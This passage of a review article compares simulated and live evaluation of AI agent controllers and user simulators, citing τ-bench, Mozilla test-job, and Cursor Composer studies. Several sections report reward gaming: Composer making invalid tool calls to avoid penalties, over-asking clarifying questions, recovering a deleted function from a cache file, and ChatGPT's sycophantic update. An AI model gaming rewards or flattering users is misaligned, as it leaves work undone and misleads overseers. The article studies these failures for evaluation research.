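With enough detail or reasoning, advice solved about as many tasks as execution, though the model still had to run on every turn. Qwen failed 8 of the 114 tasks even when the prompt included the benchmark's list of required actions for each task. A simulator that assumes the model always follows advice would miss those failures, although the simulated customer may have caused some of them.

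Advice can also do harm when the executor takes it. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tested this on an agent that uses Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, to complete tasks in a Linux terminal. At fixed moments, such as after two failed commands in a row or a request to finish, a controller could let the agent continue, send a short message telling it to investigate, recover or verify its work, or abandon the run. The main controller was Jev 1.13, a small decision model that picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each. Jev isn't a reinforcement-learning policy, but it makes the same kind of decision.

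The trial compared Jev with no controller, fixed rules, a small language model that answered the same questions, and a placebo. The placebo intervened at the same moments as Jev but chose at random, matching how often Jev had made each choice in earlier development runs. Each of the five arms attempted 21 held-out tasks three times, for 315 attempts in all.

Jev raised the cost per attempt by 19% (95% interval 2% to 36%), and the pass rate was 73.0% both with Jev and without a controller. The interval for the difference in pass rate is −11.1 to +12.7 points, so a moderate gain or loss remains possible. The rules raised cost by 24% and the small language model raised it by 47%, while the placebo changed it by −2% (interval −22% to +16%).

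Vats replayed 53 requests to finish from runs without a controller and found that Jev would usually give a successful run a higher probability of being complete than a failed one. A developer who judged Jev by how well it ranked the runs would have expected it to help. But the probabilities were far too low, averaging 0.50 when 87% of the runs had passed. The error came from using a threshold of 0.5 to turn these probabilities into actions, which made verification far too frequent. Jev would have asked for it 29 times, and in 23 of those cases the work was already correct.

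Jev added cost through both verification and longer runs, which averaged 16.0 steps instead of 13.3. No controller ever abandoned a run, the action that could have saved the most money, even though 10 of the 17 failures without a controller ended at a time or spending limit.

Vats concludes that Jev's choices, rather than intervention itself, added the cost. The placebo comparison only partly supports this, because the placebo sent 0.33 verification messages per attempt, while Jev sent 0.51. Some of the difference in cost may come from how often Jev intervened rather than when. A placebo that sent as many messages as Jev would separate the two effects.

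### When the same action has a different result

A deterministic simulator leaves out the executor's randomness. In one telecom test with three attempts at each of 60 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B alone succeeded in 67.2% of attempts but solved only 40.0% of tasks all three times, so a single recorded session would have been a poor guide to the next one. With the controller, it succeeded in 97.8% of attempts and solved 93.3% of tasks all three times. Its four failed attempts were each on a different task, so it solved every task at least twice. Setting a model's sampling temperature to zero, which is supposed to make it always choose the most likely next word, doesn't entirely remove the randomness. Vatsa and Eiers found that their simulated customer's replies still varied slightly between runs.

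Tools can also fail. Liu and colleagues list timeouts and incomplete responses, and propose adding them to tests at adjustable rates. Logins can expire in the middle of a session, and web pages can change after the builder has recorded them. None of the studies discussed here measures how often either happens to agents or how much it lowers their scores.

The simulator has to match what happens on a retry as well as how often calls fail. Policy B's score of 0.875 assumes that each retry has an independent 5% chance of failure, which is reasonable for a brief network fault. After a login expires, however, every call fails until someone signs in again. If all the failures in the ten-step task were of this kind, B's retries would never work. As with the broken checking tool, B would lose points for its checks and gain nothing, so A would be the better policy even though the simulator's failure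 rate was correct. To choose well, the policy needs the login status in its state and an action that signs in again.

Some failures are harder to notice. A payment call can time out after the payment has gone through, so a retry charges the customer twice. On a redesigned page, a click may land on the wrong button without producing an error.

Live systems also fail in ways a simulator's builder is unlikely to anticipate. When Paul moved his controllers to a stronger model, it sometimes reasoned at such length on coding tasks that it ran out of tokens before producing the code. The program that parsed its answer then crashed, which ended the other 39 episodes in the job. After he made such replies count as ordinary failures, 2.5 to 7.5% of episodes in the affected jobs still failed this way. The trigger was a setting the controller could choose, which made the model draft a plan and revise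 it. A simulator built from the weaker model's runs would not have shown that this setting could cause these failures.

Vatsa and Eiers's work on failed test jobs at Mozilla comes closest to a direct comparison of simulated and real transitions. The controller can rerun a failed job before deciding what to do, but the logs contain results only for reruns that were actually made. So they scored each policy on 169 failures with all rerun results recorded, and separately on 1,173 failures, simulating missing results for 1,004 of them. They used two simulators, one that draws a rerun's result from a pass rate for each test, and another that treats reruns as independent and uses one rate for a whole suite of tests.

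| Cost per failed job | Simulator with a rate per test | Simulator with a rate per suite | Recorded results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller before calibration | $7.85 | $10.10 | $16.18 |
| Controller after calibration | $8.70 | $9.79 | $14.16 |
| Rule: rerun once, then escalate | $11.97 | $13.71 | $13.23 |

The controllers do better than the simple rule in both simulators but worse on the recorded results. The uncalibrated controller has the lowest cost of the three in the first simulator and the highest on the recorded results. Calibration, which adjusts the weight of each piece of evidence using past results, raised the controller's cost in the first simulator and lowered it on the recorded results.

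The dollar amounts in different columns aren't directly comparable because they cover different failures. Mozilla had rerun each of the 169 failures at least twice, so they may have been unusually hard to classify, which could explain some of the reversal. It is also uncertain whether the calibrated controller costs more than the rule, since the 95% interval runs from $1.32 less to $3.22 more.

Vatsa and Eiers point out that the uncalibrated controller and the first simulator use the same model of how tests pass and fail, so the simulator doesn't penalize a mistake in that model. But the uncalibrated controller also had the lowest cost in two other simulators they built, which didn't use any controller's model. The shared model therefore can't be the whole explanation, and a developer who tried all three simulators would only have become more confident in the wrong controller. Vatsa and Eiers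 don't count the simulated savings as evidence, which seems right.

### What have learned controllers achieved with live models?

The largest gains come from the telecom controllers, which Vatsa and Eiers computed from counts, without reinforcement learning. They froze each controller before drawing its test tasks with a public random number, so they couldn't pick tasks that suited it. The third controller raised the number of tasks that Qwen3.8-27B solved from 33 to 109 of 114, a gain of 66.7 points (95% interval 57.0 to 75.4). Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger Anthropic model, solved 110 on its own. An earlier controller raised the number solved from 22 to 42 on 60 tasks with fault types absent from its training data.

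Most of the gain came from preventing Qwen from handing the customer to a human while there were still checks to make. It had done this in 73 of its 81 failures on the third controller's test. The controller blocks such a hand-off and asks the model again, up to three times. With the controller, Qwen solved 69 of those 73 tasks.

The size of the gain depended on which model played the customer. The second controller gained 62.3 points when Qwen played the customer. On 64 of the same tasks with Opus as the customer, Qwen alone already solved 45, and the controller raised this to 63, a gain of 28.1 points (17.2 to 40.6). Both figures come from simulated customers, and real callers may differ from them in ways that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) groups under a "behavioral gap".

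The method didn't help everywhere. In a retail test, a controller raised the share of tasks Qwen solved from 60.0% to 61.7%, but the interval for the difference ran from −5.7 to +9.1 points. On 63 SymPy runs, the best controller solved 19 issues and the agent alone solved 14, but a rule that stopped at the first passing test also solved 19.

*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a controller offline, from stored runs. The controller chooses among seven operations, including retrieving information, calling a tool, checking, revising and submitting, while the executor's parameters stay fixed. For each run, the method calculates an advantage *A*, the run's score minus the average score of all runs on the same task. It then trains the controller to imitate the stored decisions, weighting each run by exp(*A*/β), where a smaller β favours the best runs more strongly.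 Every decision in a run gets the same weight, so a useless check in a successful run gets as much credit as the step that solved the task.

They tested the controller with live model runs in eight settings, with 20 held-out tasks per setting and nine runs per task. The average score rose from 0.337 to 0.519 on tasks adapted from τ-bench's shop, from 0.415 to 0.547 on database tasks, and from 0.712 to 0.812 on coding. In the other five settings, it changed by between −1.3 and +2.6 points.

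Yi and Song attribute the gains to learning when to check and revise, because a version that always checked before submitting gained only 0.1 points on the shop tasks. However, the learned controller checked in only 17.2% of its shop runs. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, those runs could have raised the average by at most 17.2 points. The average rose by 18.2 points, so some other change in behaviour must have contributed.

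These scores are also not comparable with published τ-bench results, because the paper uses its own scoring. The same scorer supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so the controller may have learned what the scorer rewards. The paper doesn't name the executor or give confidence intervals, and 180 runs on 20 tasks are much weaker evidence than runs on 180 different tasks.

Paul's two controllers learned during live runs. One was a bandit, which usually picks the configuration with the highest estimated reward and occasionally picks a random one. The other used REINFORCE, which raises the probability of configurations after they earn more reward than usual. He compared both with random choice on tool use, coding and question answering, using three models for each, for a total of nine combinations. Both learned controllers did better than random choice in four combinations and worse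 in three. On tool use with Claude Haiku, for example, random choice succeeded in 64% of episodes, the bandit in 60% and REINFORCE in 62%.

Each figure comes from 25 to 180 episodes, and if the episodes were independent, none of the differences from random choice exceeds two standard errors. So the study doesn't show that the controllers learned anything useful, or that learning made them worse. Paul writes that a fixed, optimized prompt matched or beat them in every domain and with every model. His table has exceptions, such as coding with Haiku, where the fixed prompt reached 88% and REINFORCE 95%. On tool use, however, the fixed prompt had a large lead in the 300-episode runs, and it also beat the better controller by 31 points with Claude Sonnet, a stronger model.

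Whether a controller helps also depends on what the executor already does badly. *HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a controller for an agent that investigates security alerts by running read-only queries until it can name the cause. The controller keeps a probability for each possible cause and updates it by Bayes' rule after every query. It runs the query expected to reduce uncertainty most per unit of cost. It can also end the investigation once one cause has a probability of at least 0.8 and a current observation supports that cause.

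Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weights model, never finished an investigation on its own. It chose to run another query in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when one cause had a probability above 0.999. Letting the controller decide when to stop raised the model's share of verified verdicts from 0 to 0.917, and letting it choose the queries as well brought no detectable further improvement. Qwen2.5-7B chose such poor queries that replacing them with random ones raised its share by 0.556. It needed the controller both to choose queries and to decide when to stop, and with the full controller its share rose from 0.125 to 1.000.

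The stopping rule that helped Llama isn't ideal for every executor, so developers can't assume that a rule tuned for one model will suit another. The controller also completed 0.917 of cases with no language model, so Llama added nothing to that total. The best combinations with a language model reached 1.000, and Liu and Wang attribute this to stronger models waiting for confirming evidence before they finish. A rule that stops the run as soon as its threshold is met could cut that wait short.

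A share of 1.000 is the highest possible, so on this measure the controller reached the optimum of its test environment. The environment has 24 tasks, based on eight causes that the authors chose. A third of the tasks are almost deterministic, a third add temporary query failures and delays, and in the rest the true cause changes partway through. When it does, the environment signals the change and the controller resets its probabilities. A real incident would give no such signal. There is no real-session score to compare with the 1.000, and Liu and Wang argue that none of the three public security datasets they examined can test an investigation policy.

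## What happens when the simulator misjudges cost and quality?

A simulator can correctly predict what an action will do and still assign the wrong value to the result. Liu and colleagues use the term "reward gap" mainly for operating costs, since a policy trained in a simulator that scores only accuracy learns to ignore delays and fees. Quality creates the same problem because someone has to express it as a number. The experiments on the Stackelberg controller provide the most detailed measurements, and the controller's regret bound depends on how much simulated and real values differ.

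### Training on predicted rewards

The controller is the leader in that game and the executor is the follower. The follower's response is three numbers, one each for context, prompt detail and tool budget.

Training had two stages. First, a model of the follower learned to imitate example settings for public conversations and agent logs. The examples were rules of thumb, and nobody had checked that they were the best responses. The follower model was then frozen, and the leader trained against it by reinforcement learning, with a payoff based on predicted quality and cost. The leader therefore learned to steer a model of the follower towards predicted rewards.

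### Why can't close averages guide a choice?

The author compared simulated and live results in 630 records.

| | Simulator average | Live average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 827 | 347 | 0.355 |
| Quality | 0.856 | 0.887 | 0.028 |

The simulator's average quality is close to the live average, but its average token count is far off. But a controller has to choose between actions, so it needs to know which one will use more tokens or work better. Squaring the correlations between simulated and live values shows that a linear relationship accounts for about 13% of the variation in live tokens and less than 0.1% of the variation in live quality.

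The token average is easy to correct. Multiplying each prediction by 0.3167 and adding 85.4 lowers the average from 827 to 347. But this leaves the predictions in the same order, so the correlation is still 0.355 and the simulator is no better at distinguishing actions that use few tokens from those that use many.

A good average for quality can hide a bad choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose a controller chooses how much context to keep, and its reward is quality minus 0.01 for every 100 tokens. The simulator predicts the token count correctly.

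| Context | Tokens | Simulated quality | Real quality | Simulated reward | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 300 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Medium | 600 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Full | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Average quality is 0.85 in the simulator and 0.887 in reality, and the correlation between simulated and real quality is zero. The controller keeps the full context, which adds cost without the quality gain that the simulator predicts. Its reward is 0.81 in both settings, so the transfer gap is zero. Short context would have earned 0.87 in reality, so the controller's real regret is 0.06.

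The correlation of 0.028 doesn't quite prove that the simulator ranks actions at random. Pooled records mix differences between tasks with differences between actions. A simulator that predicted only that coding takes more tokens than small talk could correlate well with live costs without helping to choose a prompt length. A simulator could also rank actions correctly within each task and still correlate poorly overall. Noise also lowers the correlation. A language model graded the quality, and if it gives similar answers different marks, even a perfect simulator will correlate imperfectly with its grades.

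Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The author also trained predictors on 2,400 real responses, collected by systematically combining tasks, models and actions. On held-out responses from the same collection, the predictors explained 91% of the variation in tokens and 43% in quality. Quality is therefore partly predictable, at least in data collected this way.

Token costs are hard to predict in other settings as well. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 coding problems. With the same model and problem, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. When agents inspected the code and predicted their own token use, the predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, and every model tended to guess too low. Using more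 tokens also did not reliably improve accuracy, which rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. A controller trained in a simulator where quality keeps rising with token use would therefore learn to use too many tokens.

### Correlation between policies

A developer choosing between finished policies needs the simulator to rank them correctly, even if it predicts single turns badly. In a robotics study, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation models on a robot in a real room and in a scanned copy of it. In the simulator, all but one succeeded nearly every time, while their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18.

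One cause of the gap was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, whereas the real one stopped. The simulator also measured each slide as a straight line, even if that line went through a wall. The models learned to take these impossible shortcuts because their score rewarded short paths. Turning sliding off raised the correlation between simulated and real success to 0.844. For path efficiency, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. These figures are probably optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues chose the simulator settings that gave the best correlation on the same nine models.

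Even before the fix, the most efficient model in the real room also had the highest simulated efficiency, but it led two others by only 0.81 to 0.80. Correlation alone doesn't show how much real performance a mistaken ranking would lose. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore also uses a measure that weights each reversed pair of robot policies by the difference in their real performance.

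A simulator can also get the average score wrong and still rank policies well. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies scored slightly higher in simulation than on the robot, but the two sets of scores correlated strongly on all four tasks. Such scores are good enough for choosing a clearly better policy, but not for guaranteeing its success rate on the robot.

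### What the live probes found

To find out where the Stackelberg simulator went wrong, the author changed one setting at a time and called the live model.

| Setting raised | Change in tokens | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Context, in a single turn | +3.9% | +0.025 |
| Prompt detail | +2,162% | +0.135 |
| Tool budget | −68% | −0.250 |

The most detailed prompts increased token use nearly 23-fold. Hints that the model had a large tool budget could lead it to call tools that didn't exist, and these failed turns used fewer tokens. A controller rewarded only for low token use would learn to cause this failure.

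Context seems to add little in a single turn, but it accumulates over a conversation. By the fifth turn, full context had used 9,586 tokens in total and low context had used 3,199. A reward based on single turns would miss most of this token use. Bai and colleagues saw the same accumulation when they broke down the costs of one coding model. Rereading earlier context was its largest expense in every phase of the work, even though providers bill repeated text at a steep discount.

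The labels on tools can mislead an executor too. When Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave tools misleading names, descriptions and response times in *AgentRobustBench*, accuracy across 21 models fell by roughly 40%. Temporary errors such as timeouts reduced it by about 30%. The researchers classify the misleading labels as a reward problem, but the benchmark measures only whether the model makes the correct tool call. The results show how easily labels distract a model, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a policy trains on the wrong reward.

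### Clipping the controller's choices

Based on the probes, settings were considered risky above 0.9 for context, 0.7 for prompt detail or 0.5 for tools. An early version of the controller crossed at least one of these limits in 99.3% of its actions. A later version did so in 79.7%, with averages of 0.19 for context, 0.18 for tools and 0.80 for prompt detail, the most expensive setting. The simulator probably underestimated the cost of long prompts, even though it overestimated tokens on average.

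The repair was projection, which moves each action to the nearest point in an allowed range. The range was 0.10 to 0.40 for context, 0.35 to 0.65 for prompt detail and 0 to 0.50 for tools. For example, an action of (0.19, 0.80, 0.18) becomes (0.19, 0.65, 0.18).

After projection, no action crossed a limit. This was guaranteed because the allowed range lies entirely within the limits, so it isn't evidence that the remaining actions are good. Projection keeps the controller away from settings known to be bad, but the controller still relies on the simulator's rewards to choose among the rest.

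### Did the repaired controller save tokens?

The main live test ran five strategies for 20 three-turn conversations each, or 300 turns in all. A small language model judged the quality.

| Strategy | Tokens per turn | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed middle settings | 933.7 | 0.888 |
| Fixed conservative settings | 703.8 | 0.899 |
| Controller, repaired | 581.1 | 0.894 |
| Controller with more detail about the task, unrepaired | 263.5 | 0.824 |
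| Controller with more detail about the task, repaired | 817.2 | 0.904 |

The author's preferred controller, in the third row, used 17.4% fewer tokens than the conservative settings (p = 0.022), based on 60 turns per strategy. The p-value implies a rough 95% interval of 2% to 32% for the saving, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because turns in the same conversation aren't independent. If the author chose this controller after seeing how all three had done, correcting for three comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.066.

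Quality was 0.005 lower, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.44). The author acknowledges that this doesn't prove quality was equal. Showing that would have required setting the largest acceptable loss in advance and then ruling out anything larger. The same rough calculation gives an interval from a loss of 0.018 to a gain of 0.008, so a loss as large as the one in the tool probe looks very unlikely on this judge's scale, but a small one is quite possible.

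The controller used 45% fewer tokens on complex reasoning, where quality fell from 0.90 to 0.88, but only 4% fewer on text writing. These differences may be due to chance, because each kind of task had so few turns.

The paper also reports a 32.6% gain in quality per token. Dividing the controller's quality by its tokens gives a gain of about 20% instead, although the same division reproduces the paper's figures for the other four strategies. Quality per token is also a poor target, because it gives the unrepaired controller by far the highest score. That controller's large cut in tokens outweighs its low quality.

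It's also unclear how much the learning contributed, because the live test didn't include a fixed setting from inside the allowed range, such as the repaired controller's average action. If a fixed setting had saved as much, the savings would be due to the probes that defined the range.

### A failure inside the safe range

The author then replayed past agent sessions, recording what the controller would have recommended. In 64.1% of the cases where coding required tools, the recommended budget was too low. The limits couldn't prevent this because they only capped the number of tools the controller could allow.

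A second repair estimates the minimum tool budget for a coding task and raises the recommendation to that level, up to the cap of 0.50. Misses fell to 1.0%, and the token saving fell from 47.2% to 34.9%. About a quarter of the apparent saving disappeared once coding tasks got enough tools. Both savings are estimates from a model of token use, because the replay never carried out the recommendations.

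The live test had not shown this. On code generation, the controller used 15% fewer tokens than the conservative settings, and the judge scored the quality of both at 0.88. The author considers such judges insufficient for coding, which should be evaluated by whether the tests pass and the patch is correct.

The controller has not yet run real sessions. In shadow mode, its recommendations stayed within the limits, but the logs didn't record actual token use, so they are not evidence of a saving. The author calls for a small live trial followed by a controlled comparison, and warns that the allowed range may not suit other models or tools. The only evidence for the coding repair comes from the replay.

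### Live rewards are proxies too

Training on real sessions avoids the simulator's errors, but the developer still has to turn what users do into a reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, is Cursor's own report on how it did this with its coding model. Cursor serves a version of the model to users, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model, in a cycle that takes about five hours.

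At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. A real attempt with a 30% chance of success averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, which is worse than the zero from a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

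Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many. Editing rates would have dropped sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

In both cases, Composer learned to avoid a likely penalty by taking an action that carried none. A controller that can hand work to a person could do the same if its reward ignores the person's time. Counting fifteen minutes for each escalation, as Vatsa and Eiers did for the failed test jobs at Mozilla, removes the penalty-free option.

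Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, while real users notice that their work isn't getting done. Their dissatisfaction helps only if it affects the reward or reaches someone who is watching. In the case of the clarifying questions, the reward favoured the bad behaviour, and Cursor found it by monitoring how often the model edited code.

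User ratings can cause similar problems. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for its ChatGPT update of April 25, 2025, which turned out to be sycophantic (too eager to please). This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Simulated coding tasks have their own loopholes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature until the tests passed. In one case, it found a leftover cache file and recovered a deleted function's signature from it. Passing the tests showed that the feature worked, but not whether the model had worked out the solution or recovered part of it.

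As agents take on longer jobs, Cursor expects users to respond less often but to judge the complete result, which should be a clearer measure of what they want. That feedback will also be harder to learn from, because in a session with hundreds of tool calls, one call to an unavailable tool barely changes the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added a hint at the turn where the mistake occurred, such as a reminder of the available tools, and trained the model towards the response it gave with that hint.

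## How do simulated users differ from real ones?

Few developers can train an agent on live users, as Cursor does, so most use a user simulator, such as the language model that plays the customer in τ-bench. The model's prompt describes the customer's situation and tells the model to play that customer. In one τ-bench shop task, the customer regrets buying a 500 ml water bottle and wants the 1,000 ml bottle from another recent order, in a different material if necessary. Some prompts also describe how users talk. For example, the prompt used in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) includes the instruction "As a user, avoid being too detailed in your responses".

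The prompt for a simulated customer can make the agent's task too easy. It contains every fact the agent will need, including the customer's second choice, and a model trained to be clear and helpful tends to reveal these facts early. The model also loses no money or time to a wrong refund or a repeated question, so it has little reason to become impatient.

Such a simulator undervalues questions, much as the ten-step simulator undervalued checks. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point, the agent succeeds only if it has every detail, and asking a question deducts 0.15 points but always gets the missing details. An agent that asks then scores 0.85 with any customer. If simulated customers give every detail unprompted in 90% of sessions and real ones in only 60%, an agent that never asks scores 0.90 in the simulator but 0.60 with real customers. Choosing the policy that scores higher in the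 simulator therefore leads to a real regret of 0.25.

### What happened when people played the customer?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared human users with simulated ones. In the study, 451 online participants in the United States played the customers in τ-bench's 165 shop and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

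GPT-5.2 solved 63.6% of tasks with people. It solved more with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% with the most favourable one. The agent, tasks and scoring were the same, so the 14.2-point difference comes from simulating the customer. This is the largest difference among many simulators, so the typical difference is smaller.

The 63.6% still comes from participants playing customers rather than from real customers. The researchers also discarded conversations in which a GPT-5 judge rated the participant's role-playing as poor, which may have removed some of the confusion that occurs in real customer service.

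The conversations themselves show why people were harder to serve. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", failed the identity check, and later couldn't say which order it was. The return took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and finished in three. The two kinds of customer also differed across all the tasks:

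| Share of customer turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggests a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The evidence that simulated customers tolerate errors is weaker. In one airline task, the agent found a reservation for the wrong trip. The human participant curtly rejected it, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer, asked the agent to add three bags to it anyway. But the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and their counts of frustrated or accusing words cover all turns, not only those that follow an error. On a subset of 50 tasks, people and GPT-5-mini expressed emotion equally often, in 1.3% of turns.

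### The User-Sim Index

The study combines these comparisons in a User-Sim Index (USI), the average of six scores out of 100:

USI = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

The four D scores compare customers' behaviour in style, giving information, clarification, and reacting to errors. If a simulator shows some habit at rate *M* and people show it at rate *H*, the match is 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*). By this measure, GPT-4o scores 7 for its rate of short turns and 48 for politeness. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares outcomes. It sorts tasks into five levels of difficulty and averages the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

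The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, for example, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1.

A simulator with a higher index can be worse at predicting success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 on the index, but its calibration error was 0.081, the same as for people. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and had an error of 0.172. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would therefore be the better choice for estimating how often an agent succeeds with people, even though it talks less like them. The researchers recommend reporting behaviour, outcomes and ratings separately.

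The researchers also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. On the same 50 tasks, the share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of turns showing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Overall, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

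### Does a passed task mean a satisfied customer?

After each conversation, the participants said whether the agent had completed their task and rated the experience. Their answers were almost unrelated to τ-bench's reward. They reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures and in about 67% of those it scored as passes. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were also nearly the same in both groups.

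The researchers rightly conclude that rule-based rewards miss much of what users care about, but customers can also misjudge the outcome. A customer who hears that a refund has gone through can't see that it went to the wrong card. Customers' judgments and the benchmark's rewards also differ on refusals. When company rules forbid a request, a correct refusal earns the full reward, although the customer leaves without what they wanted. Of the conversations that participants marked as blocked by such rules, 81% received the full reward. An evaluator needs the database check to catch wrong entries and customers' judgments to catch policies that annoy them.

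A language model's ratings are also a poor substitute for customers' own. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did by 18% of the scale, and its human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

### When are simulated customers harder to serve?

In a second study with people, simulated customers made some tasks look harder than they were. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five.

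American participants succeeded in 45.2% of tasks, against 50.0% for the simulated customer. This overall gap is only 4.8 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. When tasks are grouped by the simulated customer's success rate, the average absolute difference is 15.1 points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had never succeeded, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of runs. A test with two tasks from the first group for every three from the second would show a transfer gap of 0.3 points, although the simulator is wrong by more than 20 points on both groups.

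Luck probably exaggerates this pattern. The levels come from the same simulated runs that the study compares with people, and some tasks reach the bottom level by bad luck. An agent with a long-run success rate of 30.8% on a task with the simulator would still fail five times in a row 16% of the time. The difference at the 60% level is harder to explain this way, since luck matters most at the extremes, but it is based on only three tasks. Rerunning the simulations on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the pattern remains.

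The accuracy of the simulator also depended on who the customers were.

| Customers | Tasks solved | Average difference from simulator, by level |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated by GPT-4o | 50.0% | – |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
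| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The agent's success rate with simulated users is almost the same as with speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten percentage points higher than with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two groups of speakers remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants over 55, the gap widened to 19 points, though one of the groups had only 22 people. Differences between countries were not significant. Since the study compared white speakers of one dialect with Black speakers of the other, it can't show whether the dialect itself caused the agent's errors.

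A simulator can overestimate or underestimate an agent's success rate, depending on the difficulty of the tasks, the customers, and the model that plays them. Even in the study with 451 participants, the four simulators that developers had specially trained to imitate people gave success rates below the 63.6% measured with real people. The researchers attribute this to poor instruction-following, not greater realism. Evaluators therefore can't correct simulator scores by subtracting the same amount from each one.

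Changing the simulator can also change the result considerably. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer on all 115 shop tasks, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. The newer model may have seen the benchmark during training, so the increase may not mean that it simulates customers more realistically. A prompt that limited politeness made the simulator more accurate for Indian and Kenyan participants but less accurate for Nigerian ones.

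Even if a simulation gets the average right, its conversations could fail for different reasons than those with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. The customer alone was responsible for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones, often through ambiguity, misunderstanding or following only part of the instructions. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would concentrate on the agent's execution, but checking that the agent has understood the request might prevent more failures with people.

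### What does an assistant learn from a simulated user?

All of these comparisons kept the agent fixed, but Suh and colleagues trained assistants by reinforcement learning with different simulated users, then tested them with people. They describe the user as the transition function, because the user's reaction to each reply determines what the assistant sees next. A role-playing model reacts so predictably that this function is nearly deterministic, so an assistant can learn to handle only a narrow range of conversations, and real users soon go outside that range.

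The assistants all started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Two language models judged their conversations to supply the reward. One assistant trained with a model that had only been prompted to act as a user. Another trained with a version of that model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. To test the assistants, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person compared two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply each time.

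| Assistant | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | Win rate with people against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% (46.5 to 54.9) |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% (54.3 to 61.8) |

Training an assistant with the role-playing user raised its score in that simulator by 20 points, but people showed no clear preference for it over the untrained assistant. The role-playing simulator also scored it almost the same as an assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, while people chose the latter in 57.3% of direct comparisons between the two.

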